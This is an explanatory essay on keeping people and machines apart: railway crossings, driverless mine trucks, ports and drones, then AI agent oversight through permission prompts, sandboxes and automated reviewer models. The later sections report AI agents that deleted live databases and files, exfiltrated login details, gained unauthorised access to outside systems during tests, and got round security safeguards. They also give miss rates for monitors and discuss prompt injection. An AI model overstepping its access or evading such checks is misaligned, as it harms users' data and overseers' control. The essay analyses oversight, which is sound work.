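Money still caused disagreement. When the regulator consulted on its 2009 guidelines, some people warned that excessive requirements could delay new passenger services, and freight railways feared the burden on their own trains. The guidelines stayed voluntary, though the speed limits for crossings were already law. A railway can avoid the ban by running slightly slower, as Brightline does in Florida. The threshold has kept crossings off very fast lines, but it does not protect people beside lines where trains run at 110 mph.

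A gate doesn't guarantee separation on the slower lines either. The Federal Railroad Administration observed that a padlocked gate could often be enough for a farm crossing, but that getting people to relock it could be a problem. It suggested electronic locks connected to the signals, with a warning if the gate stayed open too long. This would restore something close to the old interlock.

### Driverless trucks in closed mines

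A mining company has an advantage over a robotaxi company because it owns the roads its vehicles use. Driverless haul trucks have worked in surface mines for more than a decade. By 2022 there were 1,070 worldwide, 706 of them in Australia, according to *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues, 2024).

Western Australia's mining regulator, the Department of Mines and Petroleum, wrote the code of practice *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015) with mine operators and equipment makers. The code advises mines to separate driverless machines from crewed ones where possible. Planners should decide where people can enter and leave the driverless area, protect its edge, put up signs and consider separate roads for light vehicles. They should also track which areas are driverless, crewed or mixed, since an area can switch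 from one to another.

Courts can use the code as evidence of what a mine could reasonably have done, although the code itself is not compulsory. A company proposing a new mine had to submit a safety plan to the regulator, and the code called for existing mines to submit an addendum before introducing driverless machines. It also called for controls that would make the mine at least as safe as one with drivers, even if the trucks lost contact with the control room. Few of the changes at railway crossings had to meet such a clear standard.

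However, crewed water carts, graders, bulldozers and light vehicles still enter the area, although it is closed to the public. Each has a screen showing the trucks' positions and their "permission lines", the stretches of road that the control system has cleared them to use. If a crewed vehicle gets in the way, the truck brakes. Inside the fence, mines therefore rely on the same kind of detection system that unfenced robots use.

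### How often people and trucks still meet

Burgess-Limerick and colleagues examined 53 published summaries of incidents involving driverless trucks in Western Australia between January 2010 and May 2021. In 18 of them, a crewed vehicle had entered a truck's permission line, and seven of those ended in a collision. Conflicts between crewed and driverless vehicles were the most common type of incident in the summaries, but the summaries don't cover all incidents, so they can't be used to calculate an accident rate.

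One collision happened because a junction in the control system was not marked on the ground. WorkSafe Western Australia's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* describes how, on a night shift in 2014, a controller directed a truck to turn right and loop round beneath an excavator. A water cart was coming the other way. The truck detected it but was moving at about 40 km/h and could not stop in time. The water cart's driver had a screen for following the truck's path but did not fully understand where the truck was going, and suffered minor injuries in the crash.

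Other breaches were easier to miss. In 2018 a light vehicle drove through a junction less than 10 metres from a truck that had braked to avoid it. The driver didn't stop or report the incident, which came to light in replays. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues suspect that the driver trusted the truck to stop. They also cite trucks driving into areas where people were working because somebody in a light vehicle had forgotten to lock the area electronically. The boundary existed only in software and depended on a person pressing a button.

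Faults bring people into the separated area on foot, as they did with the early robots. In December 2019 a communications trailer failed and two autonomous trucks stopped, as their designers intended. WorkSafe Western Australia's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 286* describes how both trucks drove forward as workers tried to board them. Light vehicles nearby had been projecting an electronic safety zone that kept the trucks from moving. When somebody deactivated those vehicles in the system, the zone disappeared and the trucks resumed operating. One worker braked from the cab and the other stepped out of the way.

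The equipment had worked as designed, as it had at Hixon. Investigators also found that staff could override functions meant to be critical safety controls, and that earlier communication faults might have made the workers less wary. WorkSafe Western Australia (2021) recommended that mines assess the risks before letting anyone override a safety control, and make it obvious in the field when a truck is safe to approach.

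The control room is another weak point. One controller told a researcher that each controller looked after about 25 trucks on average, and called the work "relentless". Requests to enter the area interrupted other tasks that needed concentration. Another researcher saw controllers go up to six hours without a break. A gate that opens only with a controller's permission protects people less if the controller is too busy to think about the request.

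Whether the mines are safer overall depends on the measure. In *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection*, Pascoe, McGough and Jansz (2022) recorded 866 incidents per million hours for driverless trucks and 968 for crewed ones at one Western Australian mine. For a truck that runs 6,000 hours a year, that is about 5.2 incidents a year compared with 5.8. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues cite the same study as showing that a mine's overall incident rate fell by more than 90% over four years, during which driverless trucks were introduced. Better roads and more experienced staff could have contributed to that fall, so the direct comparison between trucks is a better guide to the effect of removing drivers.

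Even so, an incident is less likely to injure anyone when the cab is empty. Pascoe and colleagues found that the most common hazard changed from drivers' awareness to the condition of the road. Rio Tinto has reported about a tenth as many near-collisions at its driverless sites as at its crewed ones, though this is the company's own figure.

Some workers are still exposed to driverless trucks. In August 2025 a driverless truck hit a shovel at the Escondida copper mine in Chile, a week after another had overturned. BHP, which runs the mine, said it had "totally eliminated" people's exposure while trucks moved material in the pit. But the union's leader told Reuters (2025) that workers still did other jobs in the area, such as maintaining the roads.

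### Automated container terminals

Automated ports use a similar arrangement in a much smaller space. At a typical terminal, driverless vehicles carry containers between the quay and the storage yard, where automated cranes stack them. Fences keep people out of both areas, and maintenance crews enter through controlled gates after someone stops the machines in that section.

Lorry drivers have to collect their containers, so terminals put the exchange point at the edge of the yard. A driver often backs up to the end of a stack, gets out and stands in a booth or protected area while the crane loads the lorry. At many terminals, a remote operator takes over for the last part of the lift. The driver and the moving container use the same place at different times, much as trains and road traffic did at a Victorian level crossing.

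The wait is short, and the lorry driver would have to wait for the container anyway. Letting drivers walk among the cranes would save them very little time and would force the cranes to slow down or stop whenever somebody came near.

### Drones and the rest of the sky

Aviation authorities long kept drones away from other aircraft by requiring operators to keep them in sight, or by reserving blocks of airspace for longer flights. These methods work for a survey flight or a military exercise, but they are much less practical for a company delivering parcels across a city all day, because authorities can't close the airspace for every delivery.

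The pressure to change the American rules has come partly from Congress. In 2012 it told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to integrate drones into the airspace that other aircraft use, and the agency has done so in phases, according to the FAA's *Public Involvement and Environmental Review for Drone Operations*. Operators can already get individual permission to fly drones beyond their own sight. In August 2025 the FAA proposed a general rule, known as Part 108, that would make such flights routine.

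That rule was still not final on 3 December 2026. It had been under White House review since July, and the legal deadline was 7 December (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*).

The proposal would replace much of the old separation with electronic detection and a new right-of-way rule. Small drones currently have to give way to every other aircraft. Under the proposal, a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position electronically would have to give way to the drone in certain circumstances. The change would not apply to aircraft arriving at or leaving an airport or heliport, in the controlled airspace around busier airports, or over the most densely populated areas.

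An electronic signal is a sensible way to avoid a collision if both aircraft have the equipment, but some pilots don't. If a light aircraft at 50 metres a second meets a drone flying towards it at 30, and the pilot first spots the drone 400 metres away, the pilot has five seconds to recognise it, decide what to do and turn. The proposal would make the person worse placed to detect the danger responsible for avoiding it, much as British officials did when they told road users to protect themselves at half-barriers.

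The FAA reopened comments on this part of the proposal in January 2026. According to Ryan, a later report by GAO, the investigative arm of Congress, found gaps in the FAA's planning for how drones and crewed aircraft would communicate and avoid each other.

Supporters have good reasons for wanting the change. Badgi's *Beyond Line of Sight* (2026) lists deliveries, emergency response and infrastructure inspection among the possible benefits. A drone that inspects a power line may also spare someone a dangerous climb or a low helicopter flight.

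The limits in the first rule may not last. Industry officials already describe the rule as a starting point, according to Aviation Week's *Waypoint*. *How New FAA Program Plans to Tackle Increased Drone Integration* (Daleo, 2026) reports that the FAA's next set of trials will examine drone flights at airports, in controlled airspace and across borders. The proposed exceptions cover airports and controlled airspace, among other places. Provided the FAA waits for the results, trials are a better basis for relaxing a limit than the handful of crossings that British officials had in 1963.

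### Testing the explanations

The table compares these regimes with two that partly gave way.

| Regime | Has separation held? | Built in from the start? | Main cost of separation | Who could be hurt | Who can refuse a change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-speed lines | Yes | Yes | Bridges, paid for once | Many passengers, and road users | National regulators |
| Driverless mines | Mostly, with breaches | In some; others converted | Entry controls on a closed site | Workers and contractors | The state regulator in Western Australia |
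| Container terminals | Mostly | Often | Fences, gates and short waits | Workers and lorry drivers | Varies by country |
| Drone airspace | Loosening | Yes | Flights that operators can't make | People in other aircraft and below | The FAA |
| British road crossings | Partly | Yes, from 1845 | Keepers' wages and drivers' time | Many passengers, and road users | The Ministry of Transport |
| Factory robots | Partly | Often added after early deaths | Floor space and flexibility | Usually one worker | Varies by country |

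Whether separation lasts depends more on whether anyone can save money by undoing it later than on whether it was built in from the start. British crossings had gates and keepers almost from the beginning, and British Railways still got rid of many of them. A keeper costs wages every year, so there is always a reason to remove the post, while demolishing a bridge would save almost nothing.

A bridge's share of the project's cost helps explain why railways build bridges on some lines and not others. At Hixon, the crossing was the whole project, and a £100,000 bridge would have cost nearly 12 times as much as a half-barrier crossing. The builders of a new high-speed line are already paying for land, earthworks and viaducts, so each bridge adds proportionally much less to the total cost.

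The severity of the worst possible accident is a poor predictor of which separation regimes last. A collision at an ordinary level crossing can kill many people, as happened at Hixon and Lockington, while a driverless truck in a mine would probably kill one or two, yet mines have kept more of their separation. Within an industry, however, severity seems to affect where regulators require separation. American rules ban crossings only for the fastest trains, and the proposed drone rule makes exceptions around airports and over dense cities.

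An explanation based on who bears the harm fits some cases better. Road users at crossings and pilots of small aircraft take on risks that save other people money, and both have lost some of their protection. A mining company, by contrast, pays for its own wrecked trucks and is responsible for its injured staff. But factories are also responsible for their staff, and many have taken down their fences, so this can't be the whole explanation.

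An outside body with the power to refuse is useful, but it may choose not to use that power. The Ministry of Transport could have kept trains at automatic crossings below 60 mph, but it removed the limit. The FAA has the same kind of power over drones, but Congress has instructed it to integrate them. The American ban on high-speed crossings is firmer because it sets a specific speed, which makes it clear whether a railway complies, though a regulator could change that too.

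The explanation that fits best is that separation holds where it helps the machine do its job. Trains can run at 205 mph only if nothing crosses the track. Haul trucks and port cranes have to stop whenever people get in their way, and each stop reduces production. BHP puts its driverless haulage costs at 20% below the average for its Western Australian iron ore operations, according to AMSJ, a mine safety magazine, so it has a good deal to lose from stoppages. But for delivery drones, small-batch robots and ordinary crossings, separation gets in the way of what people want to do.

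The same incentive can also cause breaches. When a truck has stopped, production depends on someone entering the area to get it moving, which is why two workers climbed onto trucks that were about to drive away.

It is easy to fit an explanation to six cases after seeing them all, but mines could test whether separation holds because it protects production. If trucks become good enough at detecting people to operate near them at full speed, keeping people out will no longer protect production. Mine owners should then start asking regulators to relax the entry rules. If they don't, something other than output was holding the separation in place.

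## How did AI agents come to act without a person approving each step?

Early proposals for containing advanced AI were stricter than the rules at any driverless mine. The AI would run on a sealed computer with no internet connection, and only a few trusted people could talk to it, through a text screen. Today's AI agents run commands on their users' computers, sometimes all night, and a second AI model increasingly decides whether to allow each command.

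### The sealed computer

In 2002 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky described an argument between two people. One suggests keeping an AI in "sealed hardware", with a single channel to its programmers, until they are sure it is safe. The other replies that an AI smarter than people would talk them into letting it out.

Yudkowsky tried this twice that year, playing the AI himself in a private text chat. The person playing the gatekeeper had to keep talking for at least two hours, and would win $10 or $20 by refusing to release the AI. Both gatekeepers released the AI. The players kept the conversations secret, so nobody else can tell why. Yudkowsky called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

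The philosopher Nick Bostrom considered similar measures in *Superintelligence* (2014), including tripwires that would shut an AI down if it seemed to behave dangerously. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) set out engineering requirements for containment. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means an AI about as capable as a person at most mental tasks.) The proposed container would block internet access and any other unintended channel, stop the AI from altering its own logs, and let researchers fully restore the computer after each test.

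They also worried that earlier proposals were "too burdensome" for projects with competitors, so they sorted safeguards by how much each one interfered with the work. Limiting an AI to a few multiple-choice answers was heavy containment, because it made the AI much less useful. Light containment took about as much effort as using a software library. They thought anything heavier was probably unnecessary for the research of the time and unlikely to be adopted.

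*Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017), by the same researchers, classed firewalls, virtual machines and software sandboxes as light measures. Developers now use much the same tools for agents. The researchers expected that anyone who used heavy containment in a race would fall behind. They also warned that a researcher might break something critical to a container's security to get round an awkward limit. That is close to what Rasmussen's boundary model would predict, and the paper appeared years before AI agents were in ordinary use.

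### From text to actions

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it could only write text. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #1* explained in 2023 that a person therefore had to act before the text had any effect. To send an email that ChatGPT had drafted, a user had to copy it into an email program and press send. This was separation by authority, but it existed because the product was simple, not because anyone had designed it as a safeguard.

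In March 2023 OpenAI announced plugins, which connected ChatGPT to the web and to other companies' software. Its first browsing plugin could fetch information but not submit forms or carry out transactions, according to *New ChatGPT Plugins Link Present-Day Internet and Third-Party Apps* (2023). OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* anticipated that plugins would book flights and order food, and acknowledged that they might take "harmful or unintended actions".

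The limits were not very consistent. The AI researcher David Dalrymple, known online as davidad (2023), pointed out that OpenAI had kept its code-running tool off the internet for safety. Yet it had worked with the software company Zapier to let ChatGPT carry out more than 50,000 actions across 5,000 apps.

OpenAI paused browsing that July because ChatGPT sometimes reproduced publishers' pages in full. It had restored live browsing by the start of October, according to *ChatGPT plugs into the internet's real-time data firehose* (Lazzaro, 2023). Concern about what an AI might do online did not prompt the pause. But reading the web carries a risk for a system that can also act, because a page may contain text that looks like instructions. Getting an AI to follow such text is called prompt injection.

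Anthropic released Claude Code, an agent for programmers, in February 2025, and OpenAI released a similar version of its Codex agent two months later. Both could run commands on the user's own computer. A programmer could ask one to fix a bug, and it would read the code, change it, run the tests and try again if they failed. It could do little of this in a fully isolated environment.

### Asking first, and fencing off

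Claude Code started with a simple form of separation by authority. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, the agent could read files freely but needed the user's approval before changing a file, running a command or using the network. Anthropic thought this could work because most users were developers, who could understand the commands.

A sandbox limits what an agent can reach, regardless of which prompts the user approves. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* describes it as a boundary that the operating system enforces around the agent's commands. The user chooses which folders and internet addresses those commands may reach. If they can reach only one project folder, a mistaken command can't delete family photos stored elsewhere, even if both the agent and the user think it is safe. In the hierarchy of controls, a sandbox is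 an engineering control and a permission prompt is an administrative one.

The sandbox still leaves gaps. An agent can damage files in a folder it is allowed to change, and Claude Code's sandbox covers commands but not some of the agent's other tools. But a sandboxed agent needs to ask for permission less often, which can save people a lot of time. Anthropic found that adding a sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%.

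Sandboxes also take work to set up. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) calls them safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability, and a task that needs the network breaks the isolation.

Developers sometimes also move parts of a system outside the boundary to make it more reliable. Anthropic first ran all of Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. If the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork didn't work at all. Anthropic then moved the agent outside, so that only the code the agent executes still runs in the virtual machine. Anthropic said this had minimal effect on security, which is plausible because the code that touches files and the network remained confined.

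### People stop reading the prompts

Anthropic noticed approval fatigue within weeks of Claude Code's launch. The more approval prompts people saw, the less attention they paid to each one. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users accepted 93% of prompts. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that the figure was 97% by August.

A high approval rate doesn't prove people were careless. If 97% of the commands were harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of them. The rate could also have risen because newer models proposed fewer bad commands. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude asked them to approve, so they were willing to say no when they had something substantial to read.

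Many users also reduced the number of prompts or turned them off:

- 62% had at some point bypassed the prompts or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system.
- 25% of interactive sessions began with the prompts off.
- In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without approval. That share was growing by about one percentage point a week, and many of the rules were broad enough to let almost anything through.

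The 62% figure groups people who once clicked "don't ask again" with people who never see a prompt, so it is easy to over-interpret. The 25% is a better measure of how often people worked without this safeguard. It is close to German safety professionals' estimate that people had defeated a guard on 27% of machines, although the 25% is a share of sessions, not machines.

OpenAI saw similar behaviour among Codex users. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that some switched to Full Access mode, which has no sandbox, or wrote overly permissive rules, while others approved commands they did not fully understand.

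Experienced users may have been supervising differently. Anthropic found that they let actions through automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupted the agent more often while it was working. This could be a sensible use of attention for someone watching a single agent, but supervising this way is much harder with several agents running at once and impossible while the user is asleep.

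### A second model takes over

In March 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. Reading files and editing code inside the project need no review. For most other actions, the reviewing model receives the user's request and the agent's proposed action. Anthropic left out the agent's explanation so that the agent couldn't persuade the reviewing model to approve the action.

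If the second model blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex in April. Codex normally works inside a sandbox, and a second model decides only whether an action may go outside it. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and refused seven. The agent found another way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. With manual approval, the user would have had to answer all 720 requests. Overall, OpenAI says Codex stops for a person about 200 times less often with Auto-review than with manual approval.

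Anthropic first offered auto mode mainly to people who would otherwise skip the permission prompts. In March, it warned that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checked every action. On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans, unless the user or an administrator had chosen otherwise. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on those plans. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* shows that by December it was also the starting mode in current versions of Claude Code for the terminal and the VS Code editor.

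British officials widened the conditions for automatic crossings in a similar way, but Anthropic gathered much more evidence between steps. It also had a strong commercial reason to take them. Anthropic reports that business users who adopted auto mode submitted about 25% more pull requests, which are code changes submitted for review. People who already relied heavily on agents may have been more likely to adopt auto mode, so it may have caused only part of the increase.

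*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer accounts published by Anthropic, reports that Claude worked nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. An agent can keep working while its user sleeps only if it doesn't have to wait for permission. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the driverless-vehicle company Nuro, usually runs three or four sessions at once, and one night he started an agent at 10 p.m. that worked until 5 a.m. and left him three pull requests.

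### Does the check catch more than people do?

Anthropic's main evidence is a study of 1,053 testers it hired through a research company. Partway through a coding session, the researchers made one permission prompt display a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the text on the screen had changed.

Testers refused dangerous commands 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. Auto mode blocked the same commands 937 times, or 89% of the time. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same.

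In this experiment, tired human reviewers added almost nothing as a second layer after auto mode. They caught only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. If they had reviewed everything it allowed, the catch rate would have risen only from 89% to 89.6%.

Anthropic sells the product and commissioned the study. The testers were not working on their own projects, and someone whose own company could lose its data may read a prompt more carefully than someone paid to finish an exercise. The testers also knew that the researchers were evaluating them, which might have made them more careful than usual. These limitations are unlikely to explain all of the difference between 13.6% and 89%, but the exact human rate probably doesn't apply to people protecting something they care about.

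Other tests help to show how often automated checks fail, though each used its own definition of a dangerous action.

| Test | What the check faced | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2026 | 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 17% |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | 1,000 invented attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| Trębacz and colleagues, April 2026 | Invented cases of an agent doing more than the user wanted | 9.7% |
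| Anthropic, August 2026 | Commands from the study of 1,053 testers | 11% |
| Anthropic and Apollo Research, August 2026 | Invented attacks, after improvements to the check | 7% |

The 17% figure is the most realistic but also the least precise. It comes from about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the second model had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

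Anthropic could have made the check stricter. A fast first filter missed only 6.6% of the 52 real actions, but it also blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. Anthropic added a slower second look at whatever the filter blocked, which cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. The reduction in false alarms matters because people may switch off a check that constantly interrupts them. Uber faced a similar choice when it delayed emergency braking to avoid false alarms, though Anthropic at least measured both kinds of error.

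Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The difference may partly reflect the kind of work people choose to review by hand. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto, told Vorwerck that he leaves auto mode and checks each step himself when working on live systems. If others do the same, the manual sessions gave agents more opportunities to do serious harm.

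In tests that the company commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in auto mode. With the extra protection off, only about 0.09% succeeded on average. The models already resisted nearly all of these attacks without it, so the tests are weak evidence of how much the check adds.

### More work, more chances to fail

A better check can still let more harm through if agents do enough extra work. In the tester study, 86.4% of dangerous commands got past a person and 11% got past auto mode. At those rates, auto mode would let through more dangerous commands than human review if agents attempted more than about eight times as many (86.4 ÷ 11 ≈ 7.9).

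The break-even point depends on both miss rates. If auto mode misses 17%, it drops to about five times. If auto mode misses 11% but people caught half of the dangerous commands instead of 13.6%, it would be about four and a half times. A person who caught more than 89% would do better without the check even if the agent did no extra work.

If dangerous commands rose only in line with pull requests, by 25%, auto mode would still let through less than a sixth as many as human review. But pull requests are a poor measure of how much agents do. Suppose a programmer used to supervise one agent for four hours a day and now runs four agents for eight hours each. Agent work would rise eightfold, from four hours a day to 32. If the agents attempted dangerous commands at the same hourly rate, auto mode's benefit would disappear.

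Agents are also gaining access to more important systems, so each miss can do more damage. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services. Such access had since become routine, partly because refusing it now meant giving up so much useful work. If the average miss did twice as much damage, the break-even point would fall from eight times as many dangerous commands to four times as many.

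Newer models may instead attempt fewer dangerous commands per hour. Anthropic says that better training and safeguards have steadily made failures less likely, while the possible damage from a failure has grown. To know which effect is larger, we would need the number of harmful actions per user and the damage they caused, before and after the change, rather than the percentage caught in a test.

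### What agents have damaged

Most of the known accidents have destroyed data. In July 2025 an agent made by the software company Replit deleted the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. He restored the data, and Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones.

Anthropic's internal incident log includes cases where AI agents deleted shared versions of code, copied an engineer's login token to an internal computer cluster, and tried to change a live database.

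Several larger losses followed in 2026:

- In April, an agent in the coding tool Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds, according to Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*.
- In July, an agent using Claude Opus 5 destroyed a live database that it had mistaken for a test one. Backups restored only part of the data, the Russian news site SecurityLab (2026) reported.
- In September, Claude Code allegedly deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'*.
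- In October, an agent reportedly deleted the final cut of an entire season of a Swedish reality competition show (Landymore, 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*). The loss came weeks before release and erased months of work, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*.

An agent that deletes 48,000 files in 103 seconds removes about 466 a second, so a user who noticed and stopped it within five seconds would still lose more than 2,300. Experienced users tend to watch an agent and interrupt it, which works for slow mistakes but not for one this fast. A backup that the agent can't reach protects much better, because it limits the harm even if nobody reacts in time.

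Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells data-security products, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. The count can't give an accident rate without the number of commands agents ran harmlessly, and it can't show whether manual or automated approval works better.

Some accidents have led companies to tighten their limits on agents. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Live-System Tests* that Anthropic added real-time monitoring, stronger sandboxes and stricter training controls after Claude agents accessed live computer systems during tests. Like Replit with its separate databases, Anthropic restored some separation without returning to human approval of every step.

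### Fixed limits or a model's judgement?

When auto mode appeared in March, Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", wrote that he was unconvinced by AI-based protection against it, because a model may not give the same answer every time (Willison, 2026, *Auto mode for Claude Code*). He wanted agents to run by default in a sandbox that predictably restricts files and network connections.

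In August, Willison accepted that auto mode was better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But Willison (2026) pointed out in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that auto mode had still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results on prompt injection. He had also predicted a "challenger disaster" for the security of coding agents in 2026, and said he would dearly like to be wrong.

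His argument is strongest where an attacker can keep trying. An accidental deletion may happen once, but someone who finds an instruction that fools the reviewing model can use it against many people. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that testers misled Auto-review, and they do not expect this kind of system ever to offer firm guarantees. They also warn that it might not stop a model that deliberately hid its intentions.

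An exercise at Anthropic in February 2026 also supports Willison. An agent sent secret login details to an outside address in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the agent's access to files and the network would have prevented this.

OpenAI replies that strict limits can make people less safe by driving them to Full Access. Machine guards that workers often bypass have the same problem. If a sandbox stopped 99% of dangerous commands but people switched it off for a quarter of their work, it would stop only about 74% overall, less than a check that catches 89% and stays on.

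That argument works well against an awkward sandbox but less well against fixed limits in general. In OpenAI's own illustration, nearly 93% of actions stayed inside the sandbox without interrupting anyone, and auto-review handled the rest. Fixed limits also have faults, and Anthropic found that the containment components it had built itself were weaker than the long-established ones. But a flaw in a sandbox and a misjudgement by a model are different kinds of failure, so using both safeguards should usually protect better than using either alone.

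Claude Code also keeps some fixed limits under auto mode. Users and administrators can forbid particular actions in every mode, and some deletions of critical files still require a person's approval. But users have to turn on the full sandbox themselves. Anthropic instructs sandbox users to set the boundary and "fix what it breaks", which is unlikely to appeal to someone with a deadline.

In November, Willison released prototypes meant to make sandboxes easier to use. *External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) describes how the agent stays on the user's computer while its commands run in a separate environment, which can access only the folders the user has chosen and has no internet access unless the user allows it. The simplest version takes two commands to start. The sandboxes work with Claude Code, Codex and cheaper models, which Willison considers more prone to mistakes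 and easier to attack. It is not yet known whether people will leave the sandboxes on when a task needs a folder or website they forgot to allow.

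## How do AI developers restrict their strongest models, and what loosens the limits?

Sandboxes and automated checks limit what an agent can do in use. Developers also limit who may use a new model and what their own staff may do with it. These limits matter most for frontier models, the most capable ones, because nobody has much experience with what they can do.

A company can offer a model only to selected customers, or delay using it for certain internal work. It can guard the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, because anyone who copies them can run the model without the company's filters. It can also let outsiders test the model and check the company's safety claims. The company sets most of these limits itself and can change them.

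### Mythos and Fable

In April 2026 Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview from general release, citing a leap in its ability to hack. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations to secure their own software. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence that June in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

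On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. According to its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, new safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. A filter had replaced restricted access, much as light beams replaced fences around robots. Far more people could benefit from the model, but the filter had to detect every dangerous request.

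Anthropic made both decisions itself. Three days after the launch, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force the company to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July, presumably with the department's agreement. An executive order that month had called for a "voluntary framework" to give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and had disclaimed any licensing requirement. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October article in Lawfare, a legal affairs publication, called the result a licensing system in practice.

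The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell what a developer must do to satisfy it, whereas British Railways could read the Requirements before it converted a crossing.

### When the safeguards are off

The safeguards on a released model often don't apply when a company or its partners use the model for testing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The usual safeguards against hacking were off, as is standard in such tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected.

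The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately left internet access on during testing. In 9 of its 43 test runs, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute no longer allows internet access by default.

Testers have a good reason to switch off the filters, since they want to know what the model can do without them. But this leaves the network boundary as the only safeguard, just as defeating the interlock on a packing line leaves only the sensor. Failures of that boundary can also go unnoticed. Anthropic didn't find one of the four incidents, which happened in January, until August, because its first search had missed some of the records. The company then scanned about 481 million records and found no other cases as serious.

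Contractors were another exception. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were off for eleven months, which works out at about 400,000 exchanges a day. In October Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, listed the company's "very strong biological safeguards" among its costly safety measures. Those safeguards may well be strong for the public, but they gave no protection in the contractor chats run without them.

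### Six weeks and fourteen days

In November, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that pausing AI development was neither feasible nor desirable, but that developers should slow down enough to steer it safely. He also announced new limits at Anthropic.

Anthropic delayed pretraining (the first and longest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that Anthropic wanted better alignment and security for the weights than it had at the time. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI had delayed training in September because one of its internal models had got round security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access.

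Anthropic had separately paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the filters that catch misuse. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that it had also limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened monitoring. Delaying a model's training postpones its creation, while delaying its release only keeps it from customers. Some headlines nonetheless treated all of Anthropic's measures as a single pause.

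Amodei also promised an experimental waiting period. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better ones. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

### How much time do the delays buy?

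The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used a model to estimate that the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The group thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic has not stopped its other research, so most of its progress continues.

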